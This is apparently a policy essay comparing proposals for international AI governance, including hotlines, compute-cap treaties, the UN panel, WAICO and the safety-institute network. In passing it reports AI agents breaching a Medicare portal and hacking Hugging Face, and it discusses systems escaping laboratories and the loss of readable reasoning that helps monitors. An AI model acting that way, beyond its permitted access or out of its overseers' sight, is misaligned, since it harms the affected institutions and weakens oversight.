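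The sender could still lie. A state that had deliberately attacked a rival could report a malfunction and ask for patience. The receiver would have to compare the warning with its own evidence, and would probably believe it only if earlier warnings had turned out to be true. A channel can start without trust, but it becomes much more useful once the two sides have some experience of each other's honesty. This may be a reason to use it for minor incidents first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should develop a habit of talking before the first emergency.

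### Unanswered calls and late warnings

Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said it was an accident. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin had had a direct telephone line since 1998, but they did not speak until a week after the bombing.

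Chinese leaders could therefore have taken the call, but they probably saw little to gain from an early conversation, because many people in China did not believe the American explanation and talking might have looked like accepting it. An AI channel could fail for the same reason after a system killed someone. Rules that keep technical messages apart from political ones could reduce that risk. Duty officers would have to acknowledge every warning within hours, and both governments would state in advance that an acknowledgement does not mean agreement. An angry government might still refuse to reply, but it would then be breaking a rule.

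In other cases, nobody would think to use the channel. Feng (2026) retells a CNN report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in China's Global Times. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board the ship after an AI chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake. One of CNN's sources said the false intelligence "almost started a war".

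Global Times presents this as a case for cooperation between the two countries, but the argument is only partly convincing. American commanders believed they had good intelligence and were unlikely to tell Beijing about a boarding in advance. A hotline might have reduced tensions if the boarding had gone ahead. But a check inside the US military prevented it, and improving such checks does not require diplomacy.

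The clearest test of incident reporting involves two allies, the United States and Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

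Mistrust between governments is an unlikely explanation for the delay, since Australia and the United States are close allies. A hotline between Canberra and Washington would have helped only if American officials knew about the breach and had a duty to pass the warning on. The reporting threshold also matters. Bessent's proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, and officials might well have decided that a breach with minor effects did not qualify. Yet an agent from one country had entered a government system in another, and the same behaviour in a Chinese ministry's network could have looked like an American attack. If allies can take three months to pass on such a warning, rivals will need a reporting duty and a deadline more than a hotline.

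### Unofficial dialogues between experts

Scientists, former officials and policy researchers from both countries can help governments work out these rules. They meet privately in what diplomats call track II dialogues. Because they cannot commit their governments to anything, they can discuss an idea before any minister is willing to support it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, has issued several consensus statements. Participants at its Venice meeting singled out verification research as a subject for cooperation, which Bucknall and colleagues give as one reason for including it in their study.

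US and Chinese researchers also work together more than those of any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Still, most American papers in that field have no foreign co-author.

Some American officials suspect that such contacts serve espionage. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the FBI had barred some Chinese scholars from visiting the United States over fears of spying. Those visits concerned general policy and took place years before the current AI talks, but the same suspicion applies more strongly to people who know how frontier models work. It is hard to dispel because the most useful participants, American or Chinese, are those who can brief their own government afterwards, and outsiders cannot easily tell such a briefing from intelligence work.

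Excluding everyone with official connections would make the meetings safer but leave nobody to report the results to those in power. Choosing the subject carefully has fewer drawbacks. Universities already ask researchers to check a foreign partner's identity and military links, but Bucknall and colleagues find that such guidance contains little about the particular technology involved. Organisers could check each agenda item against the study's four risks. Participants could then discuss how to define an AI incident, which reveals little sensitive information, and leave out techniques that make a model better at hacking.

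## The view that the leading powers need binding and verified limits

Supporters of binding limits want the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, to agree on how far anyone may develop AI and to let each other check compliance. They don't oppose hotlines, but they argue that a warning about one escaped AI system does not stop a company from building a more dangerous one the following month.

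In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports developing it and scientists broadly agree that developers can keep it safe and under control. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

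### Why the limits would have to bind everyone

An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, including those whose governments had no part in building it. Supporters of binding limits do not expect voluntary restraint to prevent this, because each developer fears that its rivals will press ahead. For example, each company has an incentive to explore designs whose reasoning nobody can read, in case a competitor does so first. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which helps researchers notice when a model is planning something harmful. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, from the research group AI Futures Project, points out that many researchers would be sorry to lose this safeguard.

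National limits have the same weakness. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Some of the strongest supporters of a ban agree. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote for the campaign group ControlAI, rejects a purely American ban on new data centres because it would weaken the United States while others could still build dangerous systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

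A binding agreement should remove the fear of being overtaken. In a prisoner's dilemma it would have to make racing unattractive, while in an assurance game it may be enough to show each government that the other is holding back. Roussel and colleagues argue that a government afraid enough of losing control would want a moratorium out of self-interest, though it might still need evidence of what its rival was doing.

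The idea gained support in the AI industry after Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed slower development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that a slowdown would need, which is a much smaller commitment than slowing down. The companies have been similarly careful. The policy researcher Tim Fist says in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* that the three leading American laboratories support having the option of a global slowdown or pause.

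### Three proposals compared

A full agreement could take very different forms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would let developers train more powerful models as long as government testers find the risk acceptable. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that would stop almost all progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

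The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario that describes, year by year, how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that governments will follow it.

Two of the proposals measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

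| Clause | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Superintelligence ban (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training of large models, ideally including military ones | Training of large models, and research into better methods | What new models may be able to do |
| Threshold | A compute threshold, with no figure yet | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, and case-by-case approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ | A ceiling on ability that rises to the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s |
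| Who decides | AI safety institutes | The United States and China, each with a veto, advised by a technical body | The United States and China together |
| After a breach | Each state has to stop its own developers | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Talks, and destruction of data centres if the deal collapses |
| How the limit changes or ends | The institutes revise the threshold, with no end date | It ends when experts agree that they can make superintelligence safe | Both powers raise the ceiling together, and lift it around 2040 |

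Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Scholefield and colleagues found that experts' proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times higher.

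The draft by Scher and colleagues combines these figures with a rule about chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a registered facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group of chips small enough to stay unregistered would be very slow at a prohibited training run.

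People could keep using existing models, even those that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but developers could add only a limited amount of further training. In 2025 this seemed a small concession. It has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because a ban on training does not prevent harm from models that already exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once existing models are dangerous, an agreement would also have to control how people use them, which requires more intrusive checks.

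Instead of a fixed ban, the conditional treaty relies on AI safety institutes, which would have to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk. But the UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Depending on how strict an institute is, it could therefore block every model above the threshold or approve them all. Each institute might also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. China and the United States would then each have to trust the other's institute to report accurately on its own country's models, so the treaty would still depend on some of the trust it is meant to replace.

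In their draft, Scher and colleagues deal with this by giving the United States and China each a veto over training runs in the middle band. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the facility and approve each run in writing. Either country could refuse, perhaps to hold back a competitor's commercial product, but Scher and colleagues accept that risk because neither country is likely to join without a veto.

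Under Plan A, the two governments decide together which abilities are too dangerous, but almost all AI research is public. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that if the research were secret, officials would depend on advice from employees of the companies they regulate. Public research would let academics and rival companies point out mistakes. Developers would still keep model weights secret to prevent theft of finished models.

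The proposals differ most on what happens when someone breaks the rules. Scholefield and colleagues list no penalty for a government that refuses to stop a developer. Scher and colleagues would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so other countries would not have to prove intent. Those countries could respond with sanctions and, if those failed, by disrupting the project. The agreement would then rely on much the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on, but with agreed rules about what triggers it.

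Plan A would make AI chips easier to destroy if the deal collapsed. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's plan for China to build its new data centres in Canada and for the United States to build its own in Mongolia. In a collapse, American and Canadian forces would move in on the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips before they could be captured. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

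A penalty that large is a poor response to a small violation. Neither government would want to lose its data centres over one disputed training run, so a rival could cheat a little at a time. The two sides might also disagree in good faith. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to learn on the job, and people around the world argue about whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes short of destruction. The AI Futures Project expects the governments to talk and perhaps agree on a ban, but that leaves open what happens if they fail to agree.

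### How long the limits should last

Scher and colleagues want to keep the limits until researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want strong protection against misuse before the limits end. They think this could take decades, and they would rather prepare for a long halt that proves unnecessary than a short one that ends too early.

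The AI Futures Project thinks a halt that long would probably collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, cites the START treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, the last of which expired in 2026. Hidden projects would also have more time to succeed, and better technology would let people train dangerous models on less hardware.

Plan A therefore uses the time to build AI systems about as capable as the most gifted humans, keeps them in guarded data centres and has them work on alignment for roughly ten years. Scher and colleagues regard this as a gamble because there may be no system that is both capable enough to solve the problem and safe to use.

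The AI Futures Project proposes Plan A, but says a full halt, which it calls Plan S, would be better if the deal is stable and more capable AI would do little for safety research. It considers Plan A better if the deal is fragile and the more capable systems are both useful and safe. But the risk of a collapse also counts against Plan A, because the two powers would build many more data centres under it. If the deal failed and the chips survived, the race would resume faster than before. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the arrangement for destroying those chips would work.

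### An inspectorate and a joint laboratory

Many treaty proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments approved its founding statute in 1956, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons later gave it a larger role. States declare their nuclear facilities, and IAEA inspectors check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities. An AI inspectorate would similarly check registers of chips and visit data centres.

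Binding, verified limits mainly address mistrust, because a government can rely on inspectors' findings instead of its rival's promises. They also let states keep different governance models, since each can use its own laws to meet the common limits. They do not reduce the capability gap, and a ban on training could preserve it.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to the START treaties in that the United States and China would verify compliance separately, with the technical body coordinating, so that neither had to depend on international officials. Scholefield and colleagues think an international inspectorate might cause less suspicion than inspectors sent by a rival. Both could be right, since governments may dislike having a rival's inspectors on their territory and still trust only their own inspectors to check the rival.

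Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because China claims the island. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The nuclear record is less reassuring about states that do not want to comply. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. The world has survived those failures, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be fatal.

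The other common model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where member states share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. A joint AI laboratory would pool researchers and chips from several countries. In many proposals, only this laboratory could train the most powerful models. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for instance, reserves training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and bans all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even by the laboratory.

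A joint laboratory could narrow the capability gap by giving members a share in models they could not build themselves. If both leading powers joined, it could also reduce mistrust, since scientists from each would see the same work. But the leaders would have to pool the knowledge they most want to keep from each other. Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt such a laboratory from their limits, which seems sensible because a system can escape from an international laboratory as well as from a private one.

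*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint laboratory with a different purpose, in which states it calls "bridge powers" would pool resources to build their own frontier models. The paper estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. The project would protect its members' sovereignty and economies, but it would add another competitor to the race unless its members also accepted limits.

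### Outdated thresholds, concentrated power and cheating

Compute thresholds become outdated because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without permission.

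All three proposals allow the limits to change. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved it. But lower thresholds would eventually cover ordinary computers, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into more efficient methods. They think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

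The AI Futures Project would also slow such research, but by publishing it, because a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors see immediately. The drawback is that secret projects would see it too. The group roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside secure facilities. The group accepts this leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. A research ban would slow open progress more directly, but it could hide dangerous discoveries from outsiders who might notice them.

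Another objection is that the agreement would give too much power to those who run it. Tracking researchers and controlling chips could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That reply is strong if superintelligence is likely soon, but someone who doubts that would see new surveillance powers and little in return. Scher and colleagues also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers, but these would protect people less in China, where courts cannot easily overrule the government.

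Smaller states have a separate complaint. The draft agreement begins with a council of two, and Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would receive a share of the benefits in return for obeying rules they did not write. Fudenberg and Koh report another worry, that government intervention would protect today's leading companies from competition. Plan A addresses this worry fairly well, because those companies would have to reveal the methods that keep them ahead.

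States outside the agreement might try to catch up while the members hold back. Scher and colleagues propose denying these states AI chips and the machines that make them, and members could use sanctions or sabotage against a dangerous project. According to Astral Codex Ten, new chips would be easy to control because all the main designers and factories are in the United States, China or places that depend on them.

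A member that cheats may be a greater danger because it already has chips and experts. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, however small their share of the total.

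None of these replies answers Anton Leicht's doubt that governments would sign at all. Plan A assumes a wise American president, which is hard to reconcile with President Trump's opposition to "robust regulation". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet. They propose to start with confidence-building and transparency, small steps that others recommend for their own sake, and then add the binding limits in stages.

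## The view that every country needs a seat

The draft agreement that gives the United States and China a veto each would leave about 190 other countries living under rules written by two governments. People who want universal bodies think this is unfair and doubt that it would work. They want every state to have a say in governing AI, usually through the United Nations.

The UN's leaders, China and many developing countries give similar arguments for including every country, but they disagree about how much control governments should have and where the work should happen. Since 2025 they have set up a UN scientific panel, a yearly UN meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and WAICO, a China-led organisation in Shanghai.

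### Why every country might need a say

The United Nations presents the Global Dialogue as a response to risks that no country can address alone. Suppose criminals use an American model to empty accounts at a bank in Ghana. Ghana can prosecute anyone it catches on its own territory, but it has little power over the developer whose safeguards failed. Ghana has a good claim to protection, but it may not need a seat to get it, because an agreement between the United States and China that kept dangerous models off the market would protect Ghanaians too.

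Supporters answer that rules made by a few countries lack authority everywhere else. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The argument is partly practical, because a government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to spend money on enforcing it and might welcome a developer who wants to escape it. This matters more for rules about how people use existing models, which need enforcement almost everywhere, than for limits on training frontier models, which few countries have enough chips to break.

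Many developing countries also argue that they can't have safety without access to the technology. Officials can't test a model they are unable to run, or investigate a failure without trained staff. This argument is convincing for skills and testing equipment, but weaker for the most capable models, because wider access to a model that can break into computer networks gives more people the chance to misuse it. Some benefit-sharing proposals try to manage this risk by offering access to countries that accept safety rules.

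### What the UN, China and developing countries each want

The UN wants its own forums at the centre. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), researchers at New York University, also argue that the UN must lead in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But UN agencies have their own interests. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes agencies competing for mandates and a shrinking pot of donor money. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he writes that some lobby governments to strengthen their own role at the expense of other agencies.

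The 134 developing countries in that bloc wanted governments to have more influence over the scientific panel than rich countries would accept. They also want computing power, data and training. They are unlikely to share a single view on how dangerous frontier models are, and can more easily agree that they need more investment.

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. In the text it submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) describes AI as bringing great opportunities and risks that are hard to predict, and calls governing it a task for all countries. In the initiative, China asks governments to give development and security equal weight and to build consensus through dialogue.

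That principle appeals to poorer countries because it counts against any safety regime that would keep them from using AI. Beijing can also cite it against American controls on chips. Yet China builds frontier models, and most of the countries it claims to speak for do not. A limit on the most capable models would restrict China a great deal and Laos hardly at all, so the two could easily disagree about whether to accept one.

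### A scientific panel independent of governments

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Their terms last three years (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines.

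The panel's annual reports summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Between reports, it can publish short briefs on particular subjects, whose science is checked less thoroughly. According to CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the panel's mandate is to assess the science, not to prescribe policy. It can therefore report that safeguards are falling behind but cannot tell governments to stop training larger models.

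A late negotiating draft of the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), also limits the panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. This excludes AI in weapons and command systems, which the United States and China have discussed with each other. The boundary is hard to draw because a model that can find flaws in a company's software can also find them in an army's.

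Governments argued most about how independent the panel should be. The developing countries' bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give guidance on administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and the panel's design is much closer to what they wanted.

Oweke compares the result with two older bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES).

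| | UN panel on AI | Climate and biodiversity panels |
|---|---|---|
| Main reports | Every year | Every six to seven years (climate) or three years (biodiversity) |
| Choice of questions | Left to the experts | Governments help to define them |
| Government role in reports | Kept at a distance | Governments review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers |
| Rules of procedure | The founding resolution sets out no process for writing them | A plenary of all member states decides them |

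Developing countries asked for a weaker link to the AI panel than governments have with the climate panel, so their demand was hardly extreme. A government that has approved a summary finds it harder to dismiss the findings later. But approval is slow, and disputes between governments have made it increasingly difficult at the climate panel. ChatGPT did not exist six years before the AI panel's first report, so an assessment cycle as long as the climate panel's would produce reports on models that nobody uses any more.

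One compromise would be to give governments a few weeks to comment on a draft while leaving the experts free to reject their comments. The panel would keep its yearly schedule, and governments would have less reason to complain that they weren't consulted.

Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, which fund much AI research, but four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Excluding them would remove an obvious conflict of interest at the expense of losing people who know how companies build and test frontier models. Such conflicts are harder to manage because the resolution is vague. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they left them out. The climate and biodiversity panels have a plenary to settle such matters.

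### What the panel reported in July 2026

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also says that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that conclusive evidence may come too late for them to act on it.

This supports the objection that Anton Leicht's agreements, prepared for use after a disaster, could come too late. But it doesn't refute his prediction, because governments may wait too long even after scientists warn them not to.

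The report also considers who benefits from AI. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights, culture and child safety, and how institutions manage AI. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the panel found that AI could greatly improve science, health care, education and farming, but the benefits will not reach people fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and international cooperation. More than a billion people already use conversational AI every week (UN News, 2026).

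The report covers seven areas in 59 pages, which leaves only about eight pages for each. The panel also relies on existing research, so it can say little about dangers that only the companies have seen. The report is most useful to governments that have few experts of their own. According to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, the co-chairs call the report a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries where nobody develops AI. A health minister in a small country can now cite the same assessment as the American delegation, without depending on a company's or a foreign government's account of the risks.

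Because the panel may not recommend policies, Guterres himself urged governments to act, telling them at the launch, "do not wait". He argued that the longer AI develops without common rules, the less influence governments and the public will have over the results.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments discussed the report on 6 and 7 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Far more countries took part than at the Bletchley summit, although at least 30 UN members sent no delegation.

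With so many participants, the Dialogue had little time for negotiation. It meets once a year for up to two days, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for five minutes, the speeches alone would have taken nearly 14 hours.

The main result was a summary published in September, in which the co-chairs saw "four areas of emerging convergence". The first two, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are that AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern it. Participants also called for the protection of human rights and children. The co-chairs wrote that developing countries in particular needed the capacity to develop, shape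 and govern AI themselves, beyond access to finished products.

The summary by two ambassadors is not binding, and few governments would oppose the themes that recurred in Geneva. The co-chairs acknowledged that participants still disagree about what AI governance should cover, what should come first and which institutions should do the work.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They have a harder job than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into the UN's September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the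 2024 agreement that led to both the panel and the Dialogue. The panel will publish its next annual report in time for the New York meeting.

Washington's rejection of global governance makes a strong common understanding unlikely. If the co-chairs seek everyone's agreement, Washington can hold out for a text about training and investment. If they settle for a large majority, the text may lack the support of the United States, whose companies build most frontier models. A third of a page that both Washington and Beijing accepted, for example on how to define an AI incident, might do more for safety than a long declaration without US support.

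### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) argues that the summer's meetings show the two powers moving further apart.

The agreement describes an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the organisation is meant to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body for post-Soviet countries, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising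 technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report in Chinese, describes three priorities for WAICO. The first is to help members build AI skills through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage industrial projects. The third is to support the UN's role and help carry out the Global Digital Compact.

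None of these priorities involves testing frontier models, warning others of incidents or limiting development. Xinhua reports that membership will not place unnecessary restrictions on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. The promise about cooperation may reassure governments that fear losing American chips if they join. Leicht predicted that this fear would cause a Chinese-led agreement to fail, but he had in mind an agreement with real obligations. WAICO appears to require so little of its members that Washington has less reason to punish countries for joining.

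The agreement also covers the organisation's structure, decision-making and membership, but neither Xinhua nor the Chinese foreign ministry says which organs WAICO will have, how members will vote or who will pay. Those details will largely determine how much power China has. If each member has one vote, the others could outvote China. If decisions need consensus, any member, including China, could block them. If China pays most of the budget, it will have considerable influence under either rule.

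*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Neither the United States nor any EU country is among those named. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) adds Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania.

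China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, the business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported. The ministry was still talking about getting the organization running, so there is no record yet of what it does for its members.

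### Service to excluded countries or Chinese influence

Xi calls WAICO an answer to the Global South, meaning the world's developing countries. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), an article in China's state-run Economic Daily, describes these countries as badly under-represented in AI governance and the existing system as fragmented. Under-representation is a real problem, and WAICO offers more immediate help than a UN summary, since a ministry with no AI specialists could send staff for training or find a supplier. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said it could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

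China's complaint about fragmentation is harder to accept because China has founded another organisation, WAICO. It could end up doing much the same work as the UN, but from Shanghai and without the United States. China says the two will cooperate, which is plausible for training courses but less so for technical standards, where governments and companies compete to have their own methods adopted.

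Sceptics see the organisation as a Chinese bid for influence. When China first proposed it, Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the plan as a test of whether Beijing could turn its economic weight into lasting influence over the rules for AI. Common standards could favour Chinese products, as some Chinese-backed telecommunications standards already have. A service that matches buyers with suppliers would also benefit China, which has more than 6,200 AI companies, especially if few other members have much to sell.

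WAICO's membership gives some support to both readings. Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela have obvious reasons to join a body that Washington does not control. But Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam also do a great deal of business with the United States and are unlikely to have joined to take China's side. They may simply want what WAICO offers, though a country can get useful training from it and still become dependent on Chinese systems.

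What WAICO does will be better evidence of whose interests it serves than who its members are. If American or European companies can offer their models through it on equal terms, the case for seeing it as a sales channel will weaken. It will face a harder test if a Chinese model causes serious harm in a member country. If WAICO puts its members first, it will help that country investigate and warn the others, even if the findings embarrass China, its host.

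## The view that willing countries should go ahead without the rest

Some governments and researchers think countries that already agree about the dangers of AI should begin safety work among themselves and let others join later. They don't want this work to wait for the United Nations, or for an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

A small group of countries can usually decide faster, and it can share more information. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that friendly states are more willing to exchange sensitive technical knowledge, and to trust each other's judgement when one of them withholds something. A small group may also help bring about a larger one, because states that refuse to compromise lose some bargaining power once the others can go ahead without them.

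One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries quickly set up to fight money laundering. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. So a few rich countries can write rules that most of the world later adopts. Trager and colleagues accept that it is hard to measure whether criminals launder less money as a result. They also warn that countries outside a small group may regard its rules as illegitimate and ignore them.

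### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the main group for testing AI models, formed in November 2024, when government bodies from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's 2024 mission statement described its members as technical organisations. No Chinese body belongs to it. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, so nobody had joined in 20 months. So far, this counts against the idea that others will join later, though the list does not show whether any country asked to.

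The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) points out that the new name omits "safety". The new name describes a narrower role. A government can help measure what a model does without accepting that the model is dangerous, which may make membership easier for a US administration that dislikes safety rules.

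The institutes have small budgets compared with the companies whose models they test. The UK committed £100 million over two years when it announced its institute in 2023, and Chatham House notes that major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. Institutes can save money by sharing the work of writing and translating tests.

### Three joint tests

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents the first joint test as a "proof-of-concept". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) covers a test of models in several languages. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU's part in the next exercise, which tested AI agents.

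| Results presented | Subject | Led by | US listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, San Francisco | One general-purpose model, as a trial run | United States, UK, Singapore | Yes |
| February 2025, Paris | Safety in different languages | Singapore, Japan, UK | No |
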